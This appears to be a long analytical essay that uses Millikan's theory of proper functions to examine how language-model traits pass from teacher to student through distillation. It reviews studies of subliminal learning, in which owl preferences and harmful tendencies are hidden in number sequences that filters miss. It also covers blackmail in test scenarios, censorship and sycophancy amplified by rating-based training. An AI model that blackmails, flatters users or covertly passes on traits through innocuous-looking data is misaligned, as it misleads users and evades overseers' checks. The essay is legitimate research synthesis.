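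On-policy distillation can fail to copy some of the teacher's habits. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes explicit that the grading applies only to text the student writes. If the student never praises a user's spelling, the grader has no such praise to reward, however often the teacher gives it. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that the usual form of the loss also penalises a student for putting probability where the teacher puts little, but not for dropping some of the teacher's alternatives. A teacher that praises rhythm in half its replies and imagery in the other half might therefore produce a student that praises only imagery.

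### Distillation within and between companies

A company that owns the teacher can use any of these methods, because it can read the teacher's probabilities directly. The usual aim is a smaller model that costs less to run. At Google, Hinton and his co-authors trained ten speech-recognition models and distilled their averaged predictions into one. The ten together correctly identified 61.1% of short stretches of sound, compared with 60.8% for the student and 58.9% for a single model trained in the ordinary way.

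Much of the research in 2026 concerns on-policy distillation, including versions with several teachers. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a system where each teacher specialises in one domain and a routing rule picks the teacher for each prompt. The student could then get its way of discussing poems from one teacher and its way of correcting code from another. The ten speech models, by contrast, each contributed to every target. In both cases the student has several parents, as a merged model does.

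A company that wants to distil a competitor's chatbot usually has only the text that the chatbot sends to its customers. Wright (2026), in *What Is AI Model Distillation?*, reports that OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling the model behind ChatGPT, and that Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba of distilling Claude. Grading a student's attempts takes more access because developers need the teacher's probabilities, which they can get from a model whose weights are public, whoever made it. But different families of models divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities cannot be compared directly. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) is about on-policy distillation across such families.

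Under Millikan's definition, an ancestor counts regardless of who owns it. If one company's chatbot got its flattery from another company's chatbot, the ancestors of that flattery include replies that pleased the other company's customers.

### Whether the student's behaviour is a copy

Distillation can meet all three of Millikan's conditions. The student comes to share some of the teacher's dispositions, the training program explains why, and the influence runs from teacher to student. In *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, Millikan (2021) allows copying to be indirect, "as when one person instructs or trains another".

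One of Millikan's examples resembles on-policy distillation. Cultures differ in how far apart people stand when they talk. When someone stands at the wrong distance, the other person keeps moving, so the learner comes to stand where the other person is comfortable. Nobody demonstrates the right distance and the learner need not notice learning it, but Millikan still regards the distance as reproduced. The learner makes attempts, and other people's reactions correct them. Those reactions depend on the distance those people keep themselves.

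In training on human ratings, a rater may prefer flattering answers without ever flattering anyone. The chatbot's flattery then depends on the rater's taste but doesn't resemble anything the rater does, so it is not a copy of the rater's behaviour. On-policy distillation instead grades each of the student's tokens by how likely the teacher would be to write it, so the student comes to share the teacher's disposition.

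Resemblance after distillation still doesn't prove copying. A student model has usually been trained on an enormous amount of human writing before distillation, so it might flatter users whatever its teacher does. An experiment by Hinton and his co-authors on handwritten digits shows how to separate the teacher's influence from that of other training. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when trained on the correct answers alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities. The smaller network could classify most digits without a teacher, so only the improvement clearly depended on the large network. The corresponding test for flattery would compare students of a flattering teacher and a blunt one, with everything else the same.

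The researchers also removed every 3 from the examples they used for distillation. The student then made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of these errors occurred because one number in the network, its bias towards answering "3", was much too low. When the researchers raised this number by hand, the student misread only 14 of the threes. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave that other digits were 3s, which were higher for a 2 that looked more like a 3. The student had therefore copied the teacher's ability to recognise the shape of a 3 but not its tendency to give that answer. Removing every example of a trait from the training data may therefore fail to keep the trait out of the student, though further experiments are needed to find out which traits of language models pass on in this way.

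Even a perfect copy may lack the ancestors that a function requires. The replies that a teacher produces for distillation go into a data file, where they win nobody's approval. If the same teacher also serves the public, its other replies can supply the history of winning approval, much as the copies of a master file on servers do. But a company may distil a product from a large model that it never releases. The student's flattery would then be copied from flattery that had never won a customer's approval, and any direct function of winning approval would have to come from an earlier ancestor.

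### The same behaviour from different parts

So far the copied trait has been a piece of behaviour. For traits in a model's internal workings, distillation gives a different result.

Hinton and his co-authors thought that researchers had been slow to explore distillation because they equated a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how knowledge could move to a network of a different shape. They proposed thinking of knowledge more abstractly, as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Many different mechanisms can produce the same mapping.

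A teacher model might have a component that detects the user's opinion and tilts the reply towards it. A student without this component might instead tend to open its replies with "You're right" and have another component that keeps the rest of the reply consistent with that opening. If both models give the same probabilities on every training prompt, the loss is as low as it can be, and nothing in the training pushes the student towards the teacher's mechanism.

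Under Millikan's condition, the student's mechanism is not a reproduction of the teacher's. If the teacher had produced the same outputs by a different mechanism, the developers would have recorded the same numbers, and the same training run would have produced exactly the same student. Even if the two mechanisms happened to be identical, the student's would not be a reproduction, because the likeness would not depend on what was inside the teacher.

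In practice, the two mechanisms would often leave different traces in the training data, though this argument assumes they wouldn't. A component that tracks opinions might respond to one mentioned halfway through a long message, while a habit of opening with "You're right" might not, so the student's targets on such prompts would depend on which mechanism the teacher had. With enough prompts and the teacher's full output probabilities, there might be few ways to match the teacher. A different mechanism in the teacher would then have led to a different one in the student, and to that extent the mechanism could count as copied too. Hinton and his co-authors measured errors, and we can't tell from this how often that happens. A student that starts from the same base model as its teacher might also share the mechanism just because both inherited the same weights.

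When distillation does not copy the mechanism, it reverses the usual order in biology, where parents pass on the inner cause of a trait and each offspring grows the trait itself. Matthen observes that a tiger's stripes have a closer cause than its striped parents, namely the genes it inherited from them. *Naming and Normativity* (Kiritani 2008) accordingly describes the members of Millikan's first-order families as roughly replicators, and those of her higher-order families as roughly phenotypes, the features that genes build. In distillation, each student copies the outward behaviour and builds its own inner cause. The component that produces a student's flattery may therefore have no ancestors, even though the flattery does, and in that case the component has no direct proper function.

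### How words pass between speakers

A behaviour can have a function of its own even if the part that produces it was not copied. Words are a familiar example, since a child who learns "book" from its parents copies the sound and the occasions for using it, but not the state of their brains or the shape of their mouths. The uses of a word form a first-order family, so each use can have a direct proper function.

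Kiritani connects this with the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names. Most people who use the name "Gödel" would describe its bearer as the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that Gödel had stolen the proof from a man called Schmidt. People would still be referring to Gödel when they used his name, because they got it through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. A speaker can have a wrong idea of the bearer, or a different idea from the previous speaker's, without breaking the chain. Kiritani argues that each use of a name has a direct proper function of referring to the same object as earlier uses.

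Millikan says that a mispronounced word may keep the function of the lineage it was copied from, even if nobody understands it. Likewise, a small student model might copy its teacher's compliments so clumsily that users find them insulting. If the teacher's compliments had the function of winning approval, the student's could have it too but fail to perform it.

The form of an act also doesn't determine which lineage it belongs to. People raise a hand to vote or to ask permission to speak, and in Millikan's account, which of these a given hand-raising is depends on which earlier ones served as its models. A student model might learn "Great question!" from two teacher models, where the phrase served to please people in one and to add a sentence of text before the answer in the other. The student's phrase could belong to either lineage or both, and researchers couldn't tell which by examining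 the phrase.

However, speakers and student models differ in why they copy. On Kiritani's account, people learn a name because other people's uses of it refer to something, so the effect of earlier uses helps cause later ones. In distillation, the student gets the teacher's compliments, verbal tics and factual errors all by the same process, whatever effects they had on anyone. Distillation can therefore supply the copying that a direct proper function needs, but it does not make the copying happen because of the trait's effects. If approval helped cause the copying, it must have done so outside distillation, for example when the company chose the teacher model.

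### Pipelines that make models alike

Higher-order families come from producers whose function is to make things alike. A distillation pipeline, the software and procedures that produce a student from a teacher, seems to be such a producer. Engineers design it to make students match teachers, so it gets that function from their intentions. It may also have the function directly, since engineers tend to reuse code from earlier projects, and they reuse distillation code because the earlier students matched their teachers.

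The student's inner components could get functions this way. A component with no ancestors can have a derived proper function if the pipeline performs its own function by producing it. The habit of opening with "You're right" would then have the function of making the student's replies match the teacher's. Millikan adds that an item can have a derived function it cannot perform, because producing devices sometimes work under abnormal conditions. If a hardware fault cut the training short and left the component useless, the component would still have the function of producing matching replies.

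It is less clear that the pipeline has the function of passing on flattery. One could describe its function as making the student match the teacher in every respect, whatever the teacher is like. That would be a relational function, like the chameleon's, and it would cover flattery. Or one could say its function is to pass on the teacher's competence cheaply, in which case the flattery is a by-product, like the sound a heart makes.

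The broader description seems to fit the basic method better. Developers cannot list everything that makes a teacher competent, so they have the student match all of the teacher's outputs and rely on this to copy the competence too. Earlier pipelines succeeded by matching outputs indiscriminately, and engineers still use them because of that success.

But developers can add other steps to the pipeline besides matching, such as a filter that deletes flattering replies before the student sees them. The pipeline as a whole then has the function of passing on what the teacher does except for its flattery. If the student learns some subtle flattery that the filter missed, the pipeline has malfunctioned, and this flattery doesn't belong to a higher-order family that the pipeline produces. It is still a copy of the teacher's flattery, because a different teacher would have produced a different student.

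## Experiments on which traits students inherit

Since 2025, several research groups have removed the visible signs of a trait from a teacher's outputs, trained students on what was left, and found that some students acquired the trait anyway. The traits included a fondness for owls and a readiness to blackmail. Similarly, deleting every flattering reply may not stop a student from learning to flatter. The experiments did not cover flattery, but it could be tested with the same methods.

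### A preference for owls

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that broke a strict format, which left only numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these sequences, without the instruction about owls, and asked it to name its favourite animal. It chose owls much more often than before the training.

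To check whether any teacher's numbers would have had this effect, the researchers also trained control students on numbers from a teacher that had no instruction about animals. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control students. The only relevant difference between the two groups was the teacher's preference, so the experiment tests Millikan's requirement that a different original would have led to a correspondingly different copy.

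The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. A teacher that tended to give harmful answers passed on that tendency through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They looked for signs of the traits by reading the data and by having language models classify it, but could not reliably find any. They called the phenomenon subliminal learning, meaning that a student picks up a trait from data whose content is unrelated to it.

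Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must share a base model. Traits did transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same weights.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a teacher and a student start from the same weights, a single, sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds that the measure of distance here is the teacher's own loss, the quantity that the teacher's training was meant to reduce.

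A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0, illustrates the idea. Weight *a* determines how strongly the model favours owls, but it also slightly affects which numbers the model writes. The model's score for writing "7" is *a* + 2*b*.

Training the teacher to favour owls raises its *a* to 0.1, so its score for "7" rises from 0 to 0.1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and is trained to match that score. Its score is 0.1 too low, so with a learning rate of 0.1, training raises *a* by 0.01 and *b*, which affects the score twice as much, by 0.02. The student now favours owls slightly, although it was trained only on its score for "7". If the teacher had been trained to disfavour owls and its *a* had fallen to −0.1, the student's *a* would have fallen by 0.01.

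In general, let *d* be the teacher's change in weights, here (0.1, 0), and let *J* record how much the output changes with each weight, here (1, 2). For small changes, the teacher's output differs from the student's by *J*·*d*. With learning rate η, the student's step is

Δ = η (*J*·*d*) *J*

and its overlap with the teacher's change is

Δ·*d* = η (*J*·*d*)²

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points against the teacher's. But the overlap can be zero, and the student would have learned nothing about owls if the score for "7" had depended only on *b*.

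The argument fails if the student starts with different weights. Suppose its *b* starts at 0.15 instead of 0. Its score for "7" is then 0.3, above the teacher's 0.1, so training lowers both weights. Its *a* falls to −0.02, and the student favours owls less than it did before training.

The theorem covers less than the experiments do. It concerns a teacher that acquired its trait through training, whereas the teacher in the main experiment was only instructed to love owls. It also covers just one small training step, and Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that this doesn't describe real training, which takes many steps during which *J* keeps changing. Their analysis of a small image classifier suggests that part of the alignment survives longer training.

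Models with different starting points can pass traits to each other, a possibility the theorem also leaves open. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on numbers from teachers that favoured a particular animal. They counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
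|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the 14% is far more than chance would produce. With on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A shared base model therefore makes copying much stronger, at least through numbers, but isn't necessary for it. Copying can also work better in one direction than the other. The smallest Pythia model in the bear experiments passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little of it from them.

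A shared base model doesn't guarantee copying either. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with three models, using each as both teacher and student. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Gemma showed a smaller effect overall, and Ministral showed almost none.

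Qwen students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control student did. Even if these students' preferences depended on their teachers', the students did not copy them, since copying would have made them name the animal more often.

### What the student copies

A student can also acquire a preference close to the teacher's but not identical. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers favourite colours, cities and animals, and measured how much training on their outputs raised a student's probability of giving each possible answer. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise its student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald".

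Millikan's definition can handle this because it depends on which properties the copy shares with the original. The student may have copied a broad liking for greenish colours better than the teacher's specific liking for emerald. The broader description fits the data better, since transfer was strongest among similar colours. Similarly, the student of a flattering teacher might mainly acquire a broader trait, such as enthusiasm, and researchers who tested only for flattery could misidentify what it had inherited.

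Subliminal learning seems to copy the mechanism that produces a trait, although distillation through outputs need not. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compared a teacher's activations, the internal values a network computes on the way to its output, with and without an instruction to love some animal. The instruction shifted the activations in a fairly constant direction. Training a student on the numbers the teacher wrote shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction.

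The researchers then added the student's shift to the original model's activations, and that model began to favour the animal too. Undoing the shift inside the student removed more than half of the effect. When they removed the teacher's shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. They also shifted teachers' activations in meaningless random directions, and the students learned those directions as well. A different shift in the teacher thus led to a matching shift in the student. In these students, which had the same base model as their teachers, the internal cause of the preference was therefore a copy too.

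This also helps explain why some preferences don't pass on. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's shift directly to the original Qwen model did not make it favour the animal, and students trained on that teacher's numbers did not favour it either.

Vo and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten generations of students in three lineages. In each lineage, they trained a teacher to name owls, trained a fresh copy of the base model on numbers the teacher generated, then trained another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and so on. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals, the first generation of students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The base model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers. Since every student started as the same base model, the later ones could only have got the preference through the numbers.

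The researchers also tested the tenth generation without the standard opening instruction used in its training. None of its 180 answers mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the trait on every question. When the researchers added these shifts to the untrained base model, the base model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, even without that instruction. A model can therefore inherit a trait that it doesn't show in some settings. If the trait were flattery, it could not win anyone's approval in those settings.

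### Swapping the teacher

In the owl experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher the trait. Google DeepMind instead studied traits that its Gemini models already had. Its paper *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. Versions of Gemini that had gone through only those two stages behaved much like the finished products. When another model writes the example answers, supervised fine-tuning is a form of distillation.

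The researchers picked three traits, which they called hereditary. "Date confusion" meant doubting that the year was 2026 when summarising documents from that year. "Blackmail" meant blackmailing someone in a highly contrived test scenario. "Negative emotion" meant expressing distress after a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong.

The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show these traits, and prepared four sets of answers to them. One was the original Olmo set, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Each student was a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, so the four students differed only in which models had written their example answers.

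Date confusion and blackmail persisted in the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not in the one trained on the Olmo answers. The students of Kimi and GLM also tended to score higher when their teachers did. However, students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

All four students had the same pretraining, so pretraining could not explain why only some of them showed date confusion. Without the swap, the resemblance between the two Gemini models would have been weak evidence of copying, because Google made both and similar pretraining data might have given them the same traits.

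The researchers next looked for the prompts responsible. For 734 prompts, the Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, even though Gemini had written all the other answers. Using Gemini's answers for only these prompts was enough to produce the confusion. The same was true of blackmail and 540 prompts where one of the answers involved role play. But deleting either group of prompts had almost no effect.

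Deleting the date prompts leaves the student with no direct examples of how to treat a date in 2026, so it generalises from Gemini's other 9,266 answers. Those answers might contain mild versions of the trait that nobody noticed, or together they might suggest the kind of assistant that would doubt the date. Google DeepMind could not tell which explanation was right. Swapping the answers instead gives the student hundreds of examples from models that handle dates differently.

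The researchers suggest that the student learns Gemini's readiness to play roles, which makes it more likely to act out the part of a blackmailer. But role play can't be the only source, because using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts that involved refusals also increased blackmail.

Swapping also tests copying in Millikan's sense better than deletion does, because it changes the original. A student that still doubts the date after the deletion may have learned to do so from Gemini's remaining answers, so the result doesn't show that the trait is independent of Gemini.

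Negative emotion did not depend significantly on the teacher. All four students showed less of it than a Gemini model trained on Google's own data, so the prompts seem to matter. Pretraining seems to matter too, because Olmo trained on the Olmo answers showed much less negative emotion than Gemini 3 Flash trained on the same answers. Students might still be able to inherit negative emotion from a teacher. The Olmo prompts may rarely put a model in a frustrating situation, in which case the teachers' answers would contain few examples of how to respond to one.

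Google DeepMind took the other two results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. That inference now looks weaker, since Tang and colleagues found subliminal learning between models with different starting weights.

### Teachers that differ in one trait

Swapping between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.1 as the teacher shows that the student's date confusion depends on the teacher. But the two models differ in many ways, so the cause could be a feature of Gemini's answers other than date confusion. A stricter test would use two teachers that differ only in that trait.

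Tang and Yen (2026) made such a pair in *Imprinting*. They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. In a separate test of such choices, the first avoided harm 25% of the time and the second 56%. Neither differed significantly from the original model in general ability or in how often it complied with harmful requests.

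Both teachers then answered the same questions, which were mostly about science and unrelated to safety. The researchers kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained students based on other models on the correct answers. A student based on IBM's Granite avoided harm 28% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 52% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For a student based on Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 31% and 59%.

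The difference was partly in ordinary words. At about 2% of positions in the answers, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens. Leaving those positions out of training reduced the gap between the Granite students from 23 percentage points to under 10, but leaving out the same number of random positions did not.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with a pair of teachers based on Mistral-Small, the Granite students hardly differed. The same student model can therefore inherit a trait from one teacher but not from another with a similar trait.

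Students may also inherit the name a teacher uses for itself. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, a model trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers identified itself as Claude in 52.8% of samples, compared with 2.8% after training on answers by people. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5.5 led to little transfer. The GPT-4o result is weaker evidence of inheritance, because the model called itself GPT in 70.5% of samples after training on GPT-4o's answers but also in 45.5% after training on answers by people.

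### One teacher, different students

An independent researcher repeated the work on hereditary traits using openly available models and 20,000 of the Olmo prompts. The teacher in the blackmail experiment was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed almost every time in the test scenario. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super blackmailed 4.7% of the time before distillation and 26% afterwards. A student based on Qwen3.5-9B, trained by the same teacher, blackmailed at most 1% of the time.

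Nemotron might have been better at the tasks the scenario requires because, unlike the Qwen student, it had already gone through chat training. But both students engaged with the scenario and used the email tool inconsistently, so the reason for the difference remains unclear. A third student, based on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, blackmailed at most 3% of the time, but it was probably too small to handle the scenario.

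In the Nemotron student, deletion and swapping had the same effects as in Gemini. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the blackmail rate at 26%. Replacing the answers to those prompts with answers from a model that rarely blackmailed reduced the rate to 8.7%.

A Qwen student of Gemma 3 27B expressed more distress than a Qwen student of a Llama model, even after a filter had removed every Gemma answer with any trace of negative emotion. Unlike in Google DeepMind's experiment, then, negative emotion in the student depended on the teacher. A result from one teacher and student therefore doesn't establish whether a trait will pass between a different pair.

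### Two results on Chinese censorship

The replication also tested whether a student would inherit false denials about subjects politically sensitive in China, such as the treatment of the Uyghurs. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, gave false answers on about 44% of the test items. The student was the pretrained Llama model with 3 billion weights, which originally denied about 1% of the documented facts.

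A filter classified only four of the 20,000 training examples as sensitive in China, and the student trained without those four still denied about 35% of the facts. Adding 660 questions about China with Qwen's answers raised the figure to 48%. Adding the same questions with answers from a more honest model lowered it to about 5%, so in this case, too, changing the answers worked much better than deleting examples.

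The American company CTGT got a different result. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or softens many political topics. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that in theory the student was expected to inherit some of the censorship through a kind of subliminal learning.

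To measure censorship, the researchers paired each question about China with a similar question about another country. For example, they asked about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and about the Holodomor, the 1930s famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four language models from different companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100, and the researchers subtracted the score for the other country from the score for China. A model that was vague about every famine would therefore have a difference near zero.

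On 76 pairs of political questions, the average gap was 45.45 points for DeepSeek, 0.43 for GPT-OSS-120B before distillation, and −1.39 afterwards. The change after distillation was not statistically significant. CTGT develops such models and so has an interest in showing they are safe to use, but it published the questions, evaluation code and models.

The two experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

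| | Llama student | GPT-OSS student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Student before distillation | Small pretrained model | Large finished chat model |
| Training questions | Many subjects | Financial reasoning |
| Measure | Share of documented facts denied | Gap between matched questions |
| Before distillation | About 1% | 0.43 points |
| After distillation | About 35% | −1.39 points |

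Any of the first three differences could explain the results. A finished chat model has already learned how to answer political questions, and financial exercises may do little to change that. The small Llama model had no such training. The mixed questions may also have included general political ones whose answers affected how the student talked about China, and early follow-up work suggests this may be the cause. Training the Llama model on DeepSeek's financial answers would help separate these explanations.

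DeepSeek models can apparently pass on censorship in other circumstances, since *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it.

Yu and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-OSS-120B on its own corrected answers, and this version did as well on financial reasoning as the one trained on DeepSeek's. Since a very different teacher produced the same improvement, the student's better financial reasoning was not clearly copied from DeepSeek either. If the student copied little that was specific to DeepSeek, it is less surprising that it did not copy the censorship.

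### Inheritance without selection

The copying of the owl preference that Vo and colleagues followed is well documented, but inheritance alone did not give the preference a proper function. The researchers trained eight teachers, all of which mentioned owls in every answer. The teachers differed in how well they kept to the number format, and the share of their outputs that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The researchers chose two of the three teachers for their lineages because of their high pass rates. This choice favoured keeping to the format, and the owl preference could not have affected it, because all eight teachers had it equally. Flattery could likewise pass through ten generations of students even if no user's approval had helped to preserve it.

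## How users' approval keeps agreeableness in a product line

Users' approval can help preserve flattery only if it affects which models a company builds next. Companies see signs of approval at several points, from a thumbs-up on one answer to a renewed subscription. Five links connect an agreeable answer to a later agreeable model.

| Link | What varies | Measure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
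| Rating | Answers to the same prompt | Which answer a person prefers | Paid raters or users |
| Training on ratings | Answers one model could give | Score from a reward model | Training software, with settings that developers choose |
| Live comparison | Candidate versions of a model | Ratings and return visits from a sample of users | Company staff |
| Release | Products on the market | Use and payment | Customers |
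| Succession | Weights, outputs, data and methods that the company could reuse | Whatever the staff consult | Company staff |

Researchers can study the first two links with public data and open models. Much of the evidence about the other three comes from one case, GPT-4o, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024.

### Deferring and giving in

Early tests of sycophancy kept the facts the same and changed only what the user seemed to want. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. The assistants commented more favourably when the user claimed to like a text and more harshly when the user claimed to dislike it. In another test, the user replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly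 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

Counting changed answers can be misleading, since a model may keep its answer only because it was very sure to begin with. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports two measurements on multiple-choice questions. The lead is how strongly, in log-odds, the model favoured its own answer over the one the user would suggest, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removed. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A model with a lead of 1 and a push of 2 can switch, while one with a lead of 6 and a push of 3 keeps its answer, even though the suggestion affected it more.

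Yao and colleagues measured 13 saved versions of open models from five lineages, ranging from pretrained bases to finished chatbots. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers picked ten such comparisons and found that the finished models ranked the two suggestions in the same order as their bases in 196 of 200 cases. This kind of agreeableness comes from pretraining, which happens before anyone rates the model's answers.

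Giving in during a conversation has a different origin. When the user objected without offering a reason or another answer, the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base, even among answers that the two models held equally firmly. The tendency was already there after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 lineage and increased it in OLMo 2.

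Users' approval isn't needed to explain why models defer to claims in a prompt, although it might help explain why the tendency survives. Approval is a more likely cause of models giving in, but preference training can also work against that trait.

### What raters reward

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether human raters favour answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices published by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choice when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, and raters also favoured truthful answers, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage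 points.

A study from Meta suggests that users' taste for agreement is weaker still. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They used a language model to grade answers from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation) and to label the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on. The model's judgments matched people's on about 92% of test items. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the other; the rest were ties.

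| Dataset | Raters | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

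In the first two datasets, raters favoured agreement with valid factual claims by over 14 points, so part of the overall difference is a preference for correct answers. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even from a dataset full of valid claims, a model could learn that agreeing with users brings reward.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the mistake in the prompt. The 23.4-point difference in Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts, fits the conjecture, but the overall differences don't, because HH-RLHF's is larger than Chatbot Arena's. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings in a chatbot should be especially biased towards agreement, because the users who give them are always judging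 replies to their own prompts.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Even a weak taste for agreement can have a large effect once training acts on it. A reward model gives each answer a score, r, and developers commonly fit the scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time. (In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, excluding ties.) To fit those choices, the reward model must score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

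Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(βr)

where β is the strength of the training. If the model originally agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, the odds of agreement are 1 to 4. With a score difference of 0.41, each unit of β multiplies those odds by 1.5. The model agrees 27% of the time when β is 1, 65% when it is 5, and 94% when it is 10. The raters' preference is 60% throughout.

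If the model had never agreed with the false claim, there would have been no agreeing answers to make more likely. The process needs answers both with and without the trait, much as Millikan's definition requires a comparison with things that lack it.

However, agreement doesn't always become more common when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with each of ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to each of the first nine 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth correction to it 99% of the time. On average, they choose the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons. Yet the tenth correction's score is high enough to raise the corrections' average score above the agreeing answer's, so gentle training would make agreement slightly rarer.

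Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. For each of many prompts in which the user was wrong, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

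Results for an actual product were also mixed. Sharma and colleagues studied the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Using it to choose the best of several answers reduced two forms of sycophancy. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes.

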